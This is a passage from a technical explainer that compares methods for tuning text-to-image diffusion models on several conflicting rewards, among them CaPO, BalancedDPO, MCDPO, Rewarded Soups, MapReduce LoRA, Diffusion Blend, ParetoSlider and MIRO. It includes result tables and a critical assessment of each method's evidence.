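| R | 5.0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

On aesthetics, P scores one point higher than Q and two points higher than R, so its chances of winning are 0.73 and 0.88, which average 0.81. On text alignment, its chances are 0.60/1.50 = 0.40 against Q and 0.60/1.40 = 0.43 against R.

Both calibrated rewards lie between 0 and 1, but they don't have equal influence. The aesthetic values span 0.61 and the text alignment values only 0.15, so aesthetics counts about four times as much in the mean. Much of this difference comes from the formula for VQAScore. Lee and colleagues could have raised both scores to a power $\alpha$ before comparing them, but settled on $\alpha=1$. With $\alpha=5$, Q's chance of beating P on text alignment would be 88% instead of 60%, so $\alpha$ works much like a weight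 on text alignment.

### Fronts for choosing pairs, a mean for the target

Like POCA, CaPO next uses dominance to identify two sets of images: an upper front, which is the Pareto front, and a lower front of images that dominate no others. It removes duplicates between the two, then draws a winner at random from the upper front and a loser from the lower one.

In the example, Q dominates R, while P neither dominates nor is dominated. P belongs to both fronts, so it drops out, leaving Q as the winner and R as the loser. Choosing by the highest and lowest mean would instead have made P the winner over R, even though P matches the prompt worst.

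The loss also differs from DPO's. With $u$ for the quantity inside the sigmoid of the Diffusion-DPO loss, the two losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(u),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{CaPO}}=\big(\bar R_{\text{ca}}(x^+)-\bar R_{\text{ca}}(x^-)-u\big)^2$$

where $\bar R_{\text{ca}}$ is the plain average of the calibrated rewards. DPO always gains by making $u$ larger, however slight the winner's lead. CaPO has a target, which for Q and R is 0.53 − 0.36 = 0.17, and going past it raises the loss. An older method called IPO also has a target but uses 1 for every pair.

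CaPO's target averages the calibrated rewards with equal weight. The Pareto fronts determine which pairs the generator learns from, but this average sets the balance among the rewards. The fronts don't determine which image counts as the winner, because swapping the two images changes the sign of both the target and $u$ and leaves their squared difference the same.

This matters because the "winner" can have a lower average reward than the loser. In the six-image batch from the Parrot discussion, image D scored 0.2 on aesthetics, 0.9 on text alignment and 0.4 on preference, and image C scored 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. D is on the upper front. B dominates C, which is on the lower front because it dominates no other image. CaPO can therefore draw D as the winner and C as the loser. Applying the calibration formula to all three rewards gives a target of about −0.01, so the loss treats the two images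 as nearly equal, with C slightly ahead. Training with DPO on the same pair would push the generator towards D.

A network with limited capacity and training time can't match CaPO's target on every pair, so the pairs it sees most often shape the result. In theory, the choice of pairs might not matter for the ideal generator under a KL penalty, which would match every target whichever pairs the program drew.

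### What the fronts added

Lee and colleagues trained SDXL and SD3-M on MPS, VQAScore and VILA together. They compared choosing pairs from the Pareto fronts with two alternatives. One paired the images with the highest and lowest sums of calibrated rewards. The other trained a separate model on each reward, then averaged the three models' weights. The table gives the average scores when all three methods used CaPO's loss.

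| Generator | Version | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Original | 11.30 | 0.826 | 5.95 |
| SDXL | Pairs from the sum | 11.62 | 0.834 | 6.26 |
| SDXL | Merged models | 11.44 | 0.835 | 6.26 |
| SDXL | Pairs from the fronts | 11.66 | 0.839 | 6.34 |
| SD3-M | Original | 13.39 | 0.908 | 5.79 |
| SD3-M | Pairs from the sum | 13.56 | 0.912 | 5.83 |
| SD3-M | Merged models | 13.60 | 0.911 | 5.90 |
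| SD3-M | Pairs from the fronts | 13.58 | 0.914 | 5.94 |

The fronts matched or beat the sum on every score for both generators, though often narrowly. On SDXL, both versions won 61.2% of comparisons with the original model on MPS, while on VILA the fronts won 79.2% and the sum won 75.0%.

Merging did about as well in several cases. On SD3-M, the merged model had the highest MPS score and an MPS win rate of 59.4%, against 59.0% for the fronts. With DPO's loss on the same generator, it also had the highest VQAScore win rate, 54.7% against 53.2%. Merging requires a separate training run for each reward but no rule for conflicting pairs.

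The fronts' lead over the sum may come partly from more varied pairs. The sum gives the same best and worst image each time a prompt is used, while the fronts usually offer several possible pairs. A fairer test would draw winners at random from the few images with the highest sums and losers from the few with the lowest.

Lee and colleagues got a larger improvement by giving noisier denoising steps more weight in the loss instead of treating all steps alike, a change unrelated to conflicts between rewards. It raised SDXL's win rate from 56.5% to 61.2% on MPS and from 70.8% to 79.2% on VILA.

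The model trained on all three rewards did about as well on each as a model trained on that reward alone. On SDXL, the combined model's win rate on VILA was about four points below that of the VILA-only model. On MPS and VQAScore, it slightly beat the single-reward models, with both SDXL and SD3-M.

CaPO's gains are smaller on tests that were not used as training rewards than on VILA. On GenEval, SDXL rose from 0.55 to 0.59 and SD3-M from 0.68 to 0.71, mainly through better counting and colour matching. In a user study, five raters judged each of 200 image pairs and picked the better-looking image, though their instructions also mentioned following the text. They preferred CaPO's image to the original model's 54.5% of the time for SDXL and 53.5% for SD3-M. Against a version of SDXL trained on human choices with Diffusion-DPO, CaPO won 52.0% of the time, which is within the range of chance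 for 1,000 votes.

CaPO also generates all its training images before training starts, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge often slows learning. Ba and colleagues avoid paired data. Their method combines the rewards directly and moves each batch towards its Pareto front using optimal transport, which matches one set of points to another with the least total movement.

### Letting the rewards vote

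Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *BalancedDPO*, propose a majority vote. Each of $K$ rewards votes for the image it scores higher, with $s_k=1$ for the first image and $s_k=-1$ for the second. The sign of the total decides the label:

$$s=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k\Big)$$

DPO then treats the first image as the winner if $s=1$ and the second if $s=-1$. The method can use existing image pairs and, like Pareto selection, isn't affected by differences in scale between the rewards.

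If one image dominates the other with no ties, it gets every vote, so voting and dominance agree. They differ when the rewards disagree. If image C beats image D on aesthetics and preference but loses on text alignment, C wins the vote 2–1. Neither image dominates the other, so *VIBE*'s filter would discard the pair, while CaPO's fronts can label D the winner.

Like Pareto selection, voting ignores the size of a lead, so an image that is slightly ahead on two rewards beats one that is far ahead on the third. Overlapping scorers are a problem here too, since two that reward beauty can outvote the only one that checks the prompt. Tamboli and colleagues note that developers can weight the votes, but this brings back the problem of choosing weights.

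Votes can also contradict one another across pairs. Suppose three rewards rank three images, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by 2–1. No single score can reproduce all three results, but DPO assumes that such a score exists. Its best fit to these pairs gives all three images the same score.

The experiments used four voters: HPS, CLIP, PickScore and the aesthetic score. If their votes were independent, 37.5% of pairs would end in a 2–2 tie. The paper treats ties inconsistently. Its formula gives $s=0$, so a tied pair has no effect on training, but in the accompanying explanation, the second image wins.

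BalancedDPO also updates the reference model to match the current model every 100 steps instead of keeping it frozen, so the penalty for moving away from the reference no longer keeps the generator close to the original model. The table shows win rates against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| How the training pairs got their labels | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
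|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices (Diffusion-DPO) | 70.7 | 57.2 | 56.2 | 52.9 |
| Aesthetic score alone | 52.2 | 26.9 | 56.2 | 57.6 |
| Sum of raw scores | 69.7 | 31.7 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Sum of normalised scores | 84.3 | 42.5 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| Majority vote, frozen reference | 63.0 | 60.9 | 47.1 | 53.9 |
| Majority vote, moving reference | 85.2 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 69.4 |

Summing the raw scores gave results fairly close to using the aesthetic score alone. That fits the scale problem, because the aesthetic score has more than twice the standard deviation of CLIP and about eight times that of HPS. Normalising the scores helped, and voting with a moving reference had the highest win rate in every column.

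However, voting alone did not clearly beat human labels. With a frozen reference, it was better than Diffusion-DPO on CLIP, about equal on aesthetics and worse on the other two. The large gains appeared only when Tamboli and colleagues combined voting with the moving reference.

Some of the baselines also look weak. Training on PickScore alone gave a win rate of only 43.8% on PickScore, so the model got worse on the reward it was trained on. Training on CLIP alone reached 57.9% on CLIP, far below the 78.5% from voting. Such a large gap suggests that the models trained on one reward learned poorly, although a majority vote may also pick out pairs with a clearer difference in quality.

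The win rates also make the improvement look larger than it is. Average HPS rose from 0.2708 to 0.2745, about 0.3 standard deviations, and average PickScore only from 0.1897 to 0.1899. Each model made five images per prompt, and Tamboli and colleagues compared the best score on each metric separately. A model could therefore win on HPS with one image and on CLIP with another, without making any image that was good on both.

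BalancedDPO's results on other generators are mostly positive. On SD3-M, it won 58% to 64% of comparisons with the original model on each of the four scores. On SDXL with Pick-a-Pic prompts, it won 98% on HPS and 88% on CLIP but only 44% on aesthetics. All the SDXL win rates are whole percentages, which suggests that the test used about 100 prompts. That would be too few to distinguish 44% from an even split.

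### Telling the generator who won on what

Jang and colleagues keep the conflicting pairs without choosing an overall winner. Their method, MCDPO, gives the generator an outcome vector $\gamma$ along with the prompt. Each entry in the vector covers one reward and is 1 if the first image wins, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie. With D as the first image and C as the second, the vector for aesthetics, text alignment and preference is (−1, 1, −1).

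Training uses each pair in both directions. Let $u(\gamma)$ be DPO's measure of how strongly the generator favours the first image over the second when it receives $\gamma$. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(u(\gamma)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-u(-\gamma)\big)$$

The first term trains the generator to favour D when the requested outcome is "lose on aesthetics, win on text alignment, lose on preference". The second trains it to favour C when the request is the reverse. The two terms are compatible, whereas ordinary DPO has to prefer one of the images outright. To get good images, a developer then requests a win on every reward.

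MCDPO records which image scores higher on each reward, but not by how much. Jang and colleagues argue that the ideal solution recovers a weighted sum of the underlying rewards, with signs that depend on $\gamma$. But the loss contains neither the weights nor the reward values, and it always favours the same image for a given pair and outcome vector. The data therefore can't show how much one reward should count against another.

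The generator receives the outcome as words such as "win tie", which pass through its text encoder and some added layers. Training first tunes only the added layers on preferred images, then the whole generator with the loss above. During training, the program randomly replaces some entries with ties so that easily learned rewards don't crowd out harder ones. Without this step, the win rate on aesthetics rose from 91.8% to 96.0%, but on CLIP it fell from 57.6% to 49.2%.

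In the experiments, the outcome vector recorded which image the human chose and which scored higher on the aesthetic score, CLIP, HPSv2 and PickScore. The table gives win rates against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 for versions trained with different methods, all using the same number of pairs (18% of the Pick-a-Pic total). Training did not use ImageReward or MPS.

| Training | PickScore | Aesthetic | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward | MPS | Average |
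|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pairs | 75.1 | 62.6 | 71.7 | 60.4 | 62.6 | 68.1 | 66.7 |
| DPO, no conflicting pairs | 83.6 | 84.1 | 85.7 | 62.8 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| DPO, only conflicting pairs | 62.0 | 57.0 | 60.4 | 56.4 | 56.6 | 61.9 | 59.0 |
| MCDPO, random pairs | 86.2 | 91.8 | 93.4 | 57.6 | 82.9 | 76.7 | 81.5 |
| MCDPO, only conflicting pairs | 85.2 | 83.2 | 89.4 | 56.0 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 77.0 |

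MCDPO can learn from conflicting pairs, in which neither image wins on every reward. When trained only on such pairs, it averaged 77.0%, compared with 59.0% for DPO.

The results in the table also strongly support discarding the conflicting pairs. Doing so raised DPO's average by 12 points, about four fifths of MCDPO's lead over DPO on random pairs. It also gave the highest CLIP score in the table, so neither method dominates the other. A developer with plenty of pairs might prefer the filter, since it leaves the network and the loss unchanged. MCDPO is more attractive when pairs are scarce or when there are so many rewards that few pairs survive filtering.

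Some of MCDPO's advantage also comes from how it generates images. At each step, it compares its predictions for a "win" and a "lose" request and exaggerates the difference. In a variant that controlled this effect separately, the average win rate was 74.5% at the weakest setting, below that of DPO without conflicting pairs, and 79.8% at the strongest.

Text alignment remained MCDPO's weak point. On the Parti prompts, MCDPO won 92.5% of comparisons on aesthetics but only 50.7% on CLIP, compared with 53.5% on CLIP for Diffusion-DPO. On SDXL, MCDPO used only 3% of the pairs and averaged 70.7% on Pick-a-Pic prompts, against 64.0% for Diffusion-DPO. Its CLIP result was again the lower of the two.

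When human evaluators ranked images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and four tuned versions for 100 prompts, MCDPO had the best average rank, 2.14, ahead of 2.90 for the runner-up. Its reported first-place share was 46.5%, but the five models' shares add up to only 79%, so at least one of them is probably wrong. The human evaluation didn't include DPO without conflicting pairs, MCDPO's closest rival in the automatic tests.

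Because the outcome vector is an input, users can change the trade-off without retraining. Requesting a win on aesthetics alone raised the aesthetic win rate to 95.8% and lowered the CLIP win rate to 49.3%, while requesting a win on CLIP alone gave 76.5% for aesthetics and 59.0% for CLIP. Jang and colleagues also changed the request partway through generating an image, asking for a tie on aesthetics during the first 25 steps and a win during the last 25, so that aesthetics would affect the details more than the layout. The CLIP win rate rose to 59.6%, the aesthetic win rate was still 90.6%, and the overall average stayed the same.

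## Can one model offer a range of trade-offs after training?

MCDPO lets a user change the trade-off at generation time, but only by requesting a win, a tie or a loss for each reward. A preference vector, which is a list of weights that add up to one, allows finer control. For example, a user who chooses (0.7, 0.3) for aesthetics and text alignment is requesting pictures that score well on 0.7 times the aesthetics reward plus 0.3 times the text alignment reward.

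A poster designer may accept a missing object in exchange for a striking picture, but an illustrator of a repair manual won't. Training on one fixed weighted sum of rewards sets the trade-off for both of them in advance. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) object in *Rewarded soups* that this shifts responsibility for the trade-off to the engineers and makes the choice less transparent.

With a separate generator for each trade-off, the number of generators grows quickly as rewards are added. If the reward weights vary in steps of 0.1, two rewards need 11 generators, three need 66 and four need 286. Researchers have tried to get the same range from a few training runs by merging specialised generators, blending their predictions, or giving the weights to a single generator as an input.

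### Merging specialists

Rame and colleagues train one copy of the pretrained generator on each reward, then average the copies' network weights:

$$\theta(\lambda)=\sum_k\lambda_k\,\theta_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the specialist for reward $k$, and $\lambda$ can be the user's preference vector. The result is an ordinary generator, so each image takes no more compute to generate than before. Two rewards require only two training runs, regardless of how many different trade-offs users request.

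Averaging two networks usually ruins them if they were trained from scratch. Specialists that start from the same pretrained network are different, because fine-tuning moves them only a short way from it. Write $\theta_k=\theta_0+\delta_k$, where $\theta_0$ is the pretrained network. When the changes $\delta_k$ are small, the output $f$ is nearly linear in them:

$$f\Big(x,\ \theta_0+\sum_k\lambda_k\delta_k\Big)\approx f(x,\theta_0)+\sum_k\lambda_k\,\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\cdot\delta_k\approx\sum_k\lambda_k\,f(x,\theta_k)$$

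Averaging the network weights is then almost the same as averaging the outputs.

This explains why the merged network still works, but not why it should be a good compromise. If each reward's average falls off evenly in every direction around its specialist, so that $J_k(\theta)=a_k-\|\theta-\theta_k\|^2$, then the merged network, $\sum_k w_k\theta_k$, is exactly the one that maximises $\sum_k w_kJ_k$. Rame and colleagues prove an approximate version of this for a somewhat wider class of quadratic rewards. If one reward falls steeply in a direction where another is flat, the best compromise can lie off the line between the two specialists, where merging can't reach it.

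Rame and colleagues test on real networks whether the merged network scores at least as high on each reward as the weighted average of the specialists' scores, a property they call linear mode connectivity.

Their image experiment used a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters and two aesthetic scorers. One scorer was trained on the AVA photographs, the other on a mix of real-life and manga images. The researchers generated 10,000 images and kept the half that each scorer rated higher. They then tuned a tenth of the generator's parameters on each half, which produced an AVA specialist and a manga specialist. The merged generators passed the test and scored better than generators trained on weighted sums. With 10% or 20% of the weight on the manga specialist, the merged generator beat the AVA specialist on the AVA score.

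That last result means the AVA specialist had not reached its best possible score, so merging may have helped partly by averaging out noise from training. The experiment was also an easy test of merging, because both rewards measured beauty and tuning on the AVA scorer raised the other score too. For harder conflicts, the evidence from 2025 is mixed. In the CaPO experiments, merged models came close to a model trained on all three rewards, but merging did badly in the Diffusion Blend tests below.

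### Merging more than once

*MapReduce LoRA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) merges specialists repeatedly. Each specialist is trained as a LoRA, a small set of weights added to the original network, which stays frozen. An adapted layer uses $W+BA$ in place of its original weight matrix $W$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a LoRA of rank 32 adds 64,000 numbers to the layer's million, so storing several specialists takes little extra space.

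In each round, Chen and colleagues train one LoRA per reward for a few steps, average the LoRAs, and merge the average into the network. The next round starts from the updated network. Because the LoRAs never move far apart, averaging them should remain safe. The image experiments used four rounds.

Chen and colleagues model a round as

$$\theta_i^{k}=\arg\max_\theta\Big(f_i(\theta)-\frac{1}{2\eta}\|\theta-\theta^k\|^2\Big),\qquad \theta^{k+1}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\theta_i^k$$

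where $f_i$ is the objective for reward $i$, $n$ is the number of rewards and $\eta$ sets how far a specialist may move in one round. They argue that every round shrinks the gap to the best equally weighted compromise by a constant factor, so merging once leaves most of the gap open.

The argument is slightly too strong, because repeated merging can improve on a single merge but need not reach the optimum. For a network with a single weight $\theta$ and two rewards, $f_1=-\tfrac12\theta^2$ and $f_2=-\tfrac32(\theta-1)^2$, the average reward is highest at $\theta=0.75$. With $\eta=1/3$, which the theory allows, the rounds settle at 0.67 because each specialist overshoots before the merge. A smaller $\eta$ brings the end point closer to 0.75.

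For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Chen and colleagues report gains of 36.1% on GenEval, 4.6% on PickScore and 55.7% on text-rendering accuracy. Applied to the original scores, these gains give roughly 0.93, 22.8 and 0.94. A model trained only on GenEval also reached 0.93, so the combined method matched it there. On PickScore, the combined method achieved a little under two thirds of the gain of a model trained only on that reward, which reached 23.4. Scores not used in training also rose, including VILA by 20%.

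Repeated merging reduces this flexibility. Each round builds on the previous merge, so changing the balance of an early round means retraining every later round. Without retraining, a user can adjust only the last merge.

Chen and colleagues therefore add a separate control for each reward, a new token that works as an artificial word in the prompt. They keep the generator frozen and train only the token's numerical code, so that the generator imitates the specialist's pictures whenever the token appears. Users can add several tokens at once, much as they can with Parrot's tags.

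### Blending predictions during sampling

Merging works to the extent that it approximates averaging the specialists' outputs. In an image-captioning test, Rame and colleagues found that averaging the outputs did better than merging but took twice as much computation per prediction. Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025) apply output averaging to image generation in *Diffusion Blend* and derive it from the formula for the ideal tuned model.

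That model makes each finished image more or less likely by a factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$. Now add the noise of step $t$ to all its images. The distribution of the noisy images is

$$p^*_t(x_t)\ \propto\ p_t(x_t)\;\mathbb E\big[\exp(r(x_0)/\beta)\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

where $p_t$ is the same distribution for the pretrained model, and the expectation runs over the clean images $x_0$ that could lie behind $x_t$. A denoising network in effect estimates the gradient of the logarithm of this distribution:

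$$\nabla\log p^*_t(x_t)=\nabla\log p_t(x_t)+\nabla\log\mathbb E\big[\exp(r(x_0)/\beta)\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

Tuning on a reward therefore adds a correction to the pretrained network's prediction. The correction isn't linear in the reward, so the corrections for two rewards can't simply be added. Cheng and colleagues approximate it by

$$\nabla\log\mathbb E\big[\exp(r(x_0)/\beta)\,\big|\,x_t\big]\approx\frac1\beta\,\nabla\,\mathbb E\big[r(x_0)\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

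which is linear. The correction for a weighted sum of rewards is then the weighted sum of the separate corrections. Each specialist already contains its own correction, so at every step the program only has to average the specialists' noise predictions:

$$\epsilon(x_t)=\sum_k w_k\,\epsilon_k(x_t)$$

The accuracy of the approximation depends on how well the noisy image predicts the final reward. Suppose that, given $x_t$, $r/\beta$ is normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. The exact logarithm is $m+s^2/2$, and the approximation keeps only $m$, so the error is $s^2/2$. Near the end of sampling, the noisy image almost determines the finished one, so the error is close to zero. It can be larger at early steps. Halving $\beta$ doubles $m$ but quadruples $s^2$, so the error grows as the KL penalty weakens. Cheng and colleagues also warn that the method might fail when the penalty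 is very small.

With two rewards, blending runs two networks at every step, so it takes about twice as long as running one. A faster version picks one specialist at random at each step, with probabilities equal to the preference weights. Sampling consists of many small steps, so the random choices average out. Cheng and colleagues prove that the two versions give the same distribution of images in the limit of infinitely small steps.

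They tested both on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using ImageReward for text alignment and VILA for aesthetics. They trained on 25 prompts about colours and tested on 1,000 similar prompts written by GPT-4. Each cell below gives the ImageReward score, then the VILA score, which they rescaled to run from −2 to 2. The headings of the middle columns give the weight on text alignment.

| Version | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Seconds per image |
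|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.22 / −0.14 | −0.22 / −0.14 | −0.22 / −0.14 | 5.46 |
| Retrained for each weight | 0.24 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.14 | 0.43 / −0.11 | 5.46 |
| Blended predictions | 0.05 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.36 / −0.01 | 11.11 |
| One specialist at random | 0.07 / 0.36 | 0.31 / 0.14 | 0.37 / −0.04 | 5.64 |
| Merged specialists | −0.20 / 0.23 | −0.12 / −0.04 | 0.21 / −0.14 | 5.46 |

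At equal weights, blending the specialists gave the same total score as retraining a generator for that balance. With a weight of 0.2 on text alignment, the retrained generator matched blending's aesthetic score and did much better on ImageReward. Picking one specialist at random gave nearly the same results as blending and took almost no extra computation.

Merging failed the test that Rame and colleagues proposed. The two specialists scored 0.41 / −0.17 and −0.19 / 0.47, so their average is 0.11 / 0.15. The merged generator scored −0.12 / −0.04, far below that average on both rewards. Perhaps training had moved the specialists too far apart for merging to work. Each one learned from about 96,000 generated images for only 25 prompts, which is much heavier training than one round of tuning on a fixed set.

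Blending's lead over merging grew with more rewards. Under equal weights, blending improved on the original model by an average of 0.46 with two rewards and 0.41 with four, while merging improved on it by 0.14 and 0.05. Blending also beat merging on 700 held-out GenEval prompts and on SDXL, though the SDXL test used only one prompt. All these scores come from the rewards used in training.

Two methods that need no training did worse and took far longer. One, which generates several candidates at intervals and keeps the best, took 185 seconds per image. The other, which follows the gradient of the rewards during sampling, took 122 seconds.

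The same approximation provides a control for the strength of tuning. Mixing the predictions of the pretrained generator and one specialist,

$$\epsilon=(1-\lambda)\,\epsilon_{\text{ref}}+\lambda\,\epsilon_r,$$

imitates a generator trained with a KL penalty of $\beta/\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$ the user gets the original model, at 1 the specialist, and above 1 something tuned harder than the specialist. In tests with ImageReward, the average reward closely followed that of generators retrained for each value of $\lambda$. A developer could use this to see whether a generator needs more tuning or has already had too much.

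### Giving the generator the preference vector

*ParetoSlider* trains one generator that takes the preference vector $\omega$ as an input alongside the prompt. It builds on DiffusionNFT, a training method that learns from noisy copies of finished images, so it doesn't need the probability of every sampling step as GRPO does. One round has five steps:

1. The program draws a preference vector for each prompt, and the generator makes a group of images from the prompt and the vector.
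2. Every reward model scores every image, and the program turns each reward into its own advantage $A_m$ within the group.
3. Each advantage becomes a number between 0 and 1, $\rho_m=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\operatorname{clip}(A_m/5,\,-1,\,1)$.
4. The program adds noise to the image and computes a separate loss for each reward.
5. It adds up the losses, using the preference vector as the weights.

The loss for reward $m$ and the total for an image are

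$$\mathcal L_m=\rho_m\|v_+-v\|^2+(1-\rho_m)\|v_--v\|^2,\qquad \mathcal L=\sum_m\omega_m\,\mathcal L_m$$

Here $v$ is the velocity that would lead back to the image. To get $v_+$, we take the prediction of an older copy of the network and move it a tenth of the way towards the new network's prediction. Moving it the same distance in the opposite direction gives $v_-$. The new network learns to reproduce the image when $\rho_m$ is above 0.5 and to avoid it when $\rho_m$ is below 0.5. Training also includes the usual KL penalty.

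Suppose an image has an advantage of +1.5 on photorealism and −0.5 on looking like a sketch, so its $\rho$ values are 0.65 and 0.45. With a preference vector of (0.7, 0.3), the weighted average is 0.59, and training encourages the image. With (0.2, 0.8), the average is 0.49, and training slightly discourages the image. The generator can learn from both updates because it takes the preference vector as an input.

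Keeping a separate loss for each reward makes no difference here. Each loss is linear in $\rho_m$ and the weights add up to one, so the total equals a single loss with $\rho=\sum_m\omega_m\rho_m$. Clipping has no effect either, since no image in a group of 24 can be more than 4.8 standard deviations from the average. The update is therefore the one that DiffusionNFT would make with the advantage $\sum_m\omega_mA_m$, a weighted sum of normalised rewards. The method is new in that it varies the weights during training and gives them to the network as input.

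The program draws most preference vectors uniformly from all possible weights. These draws almost never put all the weight on one reward, so the program sometimes selects such a vector directly. With three or more rewards, it also sometimes selects a mixture of just two.

In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the vector enters the network in two places. A small network converts it into numbers that the program adds to the code for the current noise level, which already influences every layer. A second small network produces a vector $\delta_\omega$ that adjusts the image features $h$ in each block of layers:

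$$h\leftarrow h+g\odot\delta_\omega$$

The gate $g$ is the one the block already uses to scale its output, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Both additions start near zero, so training begins with the original generator's behaviour. The other trained weights are in a LoRA. In FluxKontext, an image-editing model, the vector instead adjusts how the network processes the text.

### How well the slider works

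The main text-to-image test examined the trade-off between photorealism and a sketch-like look. It compared ParetoSlider at five settings with five generators trained on fixed weighted sums of the rewards, and with Flow-Multi, which gives a single compromise. It also included images generated from three versions of each prompt, which Gemini 3 rewrote to ask for a photograph, a sketch or a blend of the two.

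In the FluxKontext test, the trade-off was between following an editing instruction and preserving the original picture. The baselines included two guidance scales, which exaggerate the influence of the instruction or the original picture during sampling.

The table reports hypervolume. With each score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, hypervolume here is the area of all score pairs that at least one setting matches or beats.

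| Method | Hypervolume | Settings tested | Non-dominated settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stable Diffusion 3.5: photorealism and sketch* | | | |
| ParetoSlider | 0.870 | 5 | 5 |
| Rewritten prompts | 0.827 | 3 | 2 |
| Flow-Multi | 0.683 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed weights | 0.435 | 5 | 2 |
| *FluxKontext: instruction and preservation* | | | |
| ParetoSlider | 0.574 | 5 | 5 |
| Text guidance scale | 0.561 | 4 | 3 |
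| Fixed weights | 0.516 | 5 | 4 |
| Rewritten prompts | 0.459 | 3 | 3 |
| Image guidance scale | 0.395 | 4 | 1 |

ParetoSlider came first in both tests, which were scored by different evaluators from the training rewards. But its lead over the best low-compute alternative was small, and the comparison favours methods with more settings. On the same straight front from (1, 0) to (0, 1), for example, three evenly spaced settings cover an area of 0.25 and five cover 0.375. ParetoSlider scored 0.870 with five settings, while rewriting prompts, which needs no training, scored 0.827 with three, so the higher score may not reflect a better front. The same applies to ParetoSlider's lead over the text guidance scale, although high text guidance also produced over-saturated pictures.

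The five generators trained on fixed weights did surprisingly badly with Stable Diffusion 3.5. Given enough training, a generator trained for one balance of rewards should do at least as well at that balance as one trained for all of them. The five had the same starting point and number of training rounds as ParetoSlider. They were trained on sums of raw rewards, and *ParetoSlider* reports that they tended to collapse towards the dominant reward. Differences in reward scale can't be the whole explanation, though, because a version of ParetoSlider that also began by combining the raw rewards reached a similar Pareto front to the standard version.

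The evidence for LTX-2, a 19-billion-parameter video model, is a set of sample frames at three settings between photorealism and animation. The frames change in the expected direction, but without scores or baselines they don't support the paper's claim to match or exceed separately trained models in every setting.

The trade-off between photorealism and sketch is also unusual. A picture can hardly be a convincing photograph and sketch at once, so the ends of the slider look very different and the reward models can easily distinguish them. Users can also name either style in the prompt, which explains why rewriting prompts worked so well. Aesthetics and text alignment often rise together, at least early in training, and few people would ask for a picture that matches their prompt less well. A slider between aesthetics and text alignment might therefore cover only a narrow range, and most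 users might want the same part of it.

The test shows that a generator can learn to respond smoothly to a vector of weights. That ability should carry over to other rewards, but the size of the range and the advantage over simpler methods may not. The advantage was smallest in the image-editing test, which is closer to the usual problem because users want an edit both to follow the instruction and to preserve the picture. The Diffusion Blend experiment is more direct evidence that a range exists between aesthetics and text alignment, though it used a much older generator.

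### The middle of the slider

*ParetoSlider* also compares three ways of combining the rewards during training. The standard version normalises each reward before adding them, while the second adds them first and then normalises the sum. The third, smooth Tchebycheff, replaces the weighted sum with a rule that gives more weight to whichever reward is furthest behind. All three reached a similar front but spread the settings along it differently. At intermediate settings, the two alternatives tended to collapse towards photorealism, while the standard version changed more gradually.

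This difference can have little effect on hypervolume, but users would notice it. If pictures barely change between 0.2 and 0.7 and then switch to sketches, the slider offers little more than two styles. A preference vector only sets the weights in a sum, so a setting of (0.5, 0.5) doesn't guarantee a picture halfway between the extremes, just as equal fixed weights don't.

Control also depended on how the vector entered the network. Adjusting the image features in every block gave smooth control, whether the blocks shared one adjustment or each had its own. Turning the vector into extra tokens in front of the prompt gave weaker control, and the pictures collapsed towards one reward. Parrot, MCDPO and Chen and colleagues' tokens all specify preferences through the text. This may work well for switching a preference on, but the ablation suggests that it is poor for fine control, at least in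 this generator.

### Learning the scores during pretraining

*MIRO* (2025) moves the conditioning to pretraining. Seven reward models, including the LAION aesthetic predictor, VQAScore, ImageReward and PickScore, score the training images. MIRO sorts each reward's scores into bins that hold equal numbers of images, so only the order of the scores matters, as in Pareto selection. The generator receives the bin numbers along with the caption. A user can then ask for the top bin on every reward or for some other combination.

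The generator in this approach learns what high-scoring and low-scoring images look like, instead of maximizing rewards by trial and error. Other pipelines filter out the low-scoring images. This approach probably makes the generator less likely to drift into strange images that score well but that people wouldn't like. However, little in the training pushes it to exceed the best images in its training data.

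Some combinations of reward levels will also have few or no examples among the 16 million training images, because many of the rewards are correlated and even five bins for each of the seven rewards give 78,125 combinations. The generator has to extrapolate when a user requests one of these rare combinations. Another limitation is that the method requires pretraining from scratch, which took 500,000 steps at a resolution of only 256 pixels, so it doesn't help a developer who already has a generator.

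### Choosing between them

The table compares the methods for a developer who starts from a pretrained generator.

| Method | Training runs | What the developer stores | Network runs per sampling step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate generators | one per balance | one generator or LoRA per balance | one |
| Rewarded Soups | one per reward | one specialist per reward | one |
| MapReduce LoRA | one short run per reward in each round | the merged network and the last round's LoRAs | one |
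| Diffusion Blend | one per reward | one LoRA per reward | one per reward, or one with random choice |
| ParetoSlider | one | one LoRA and the small preference networks | one |

*ParetoSlider* criticises merging and blending because their storage grows with the number of rewards, but this matters little when each specialist is a small LoRA. A better argument for a single conditioned generator is that it needs only one training run. However, that run has to cover every balance of the rewards, and the number of balances grows quickly as rewards are added. The published tests mostly use two rewards.

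Separate specialists are easier to extend. A developer who wants to add a reward for legible lettering can train one more LoRA and leave the others alone, whereas a conditioned generator needs a new input and further training on all the rewards together. Different teams can also train the specialists, provided they all start from the same pretrained network.

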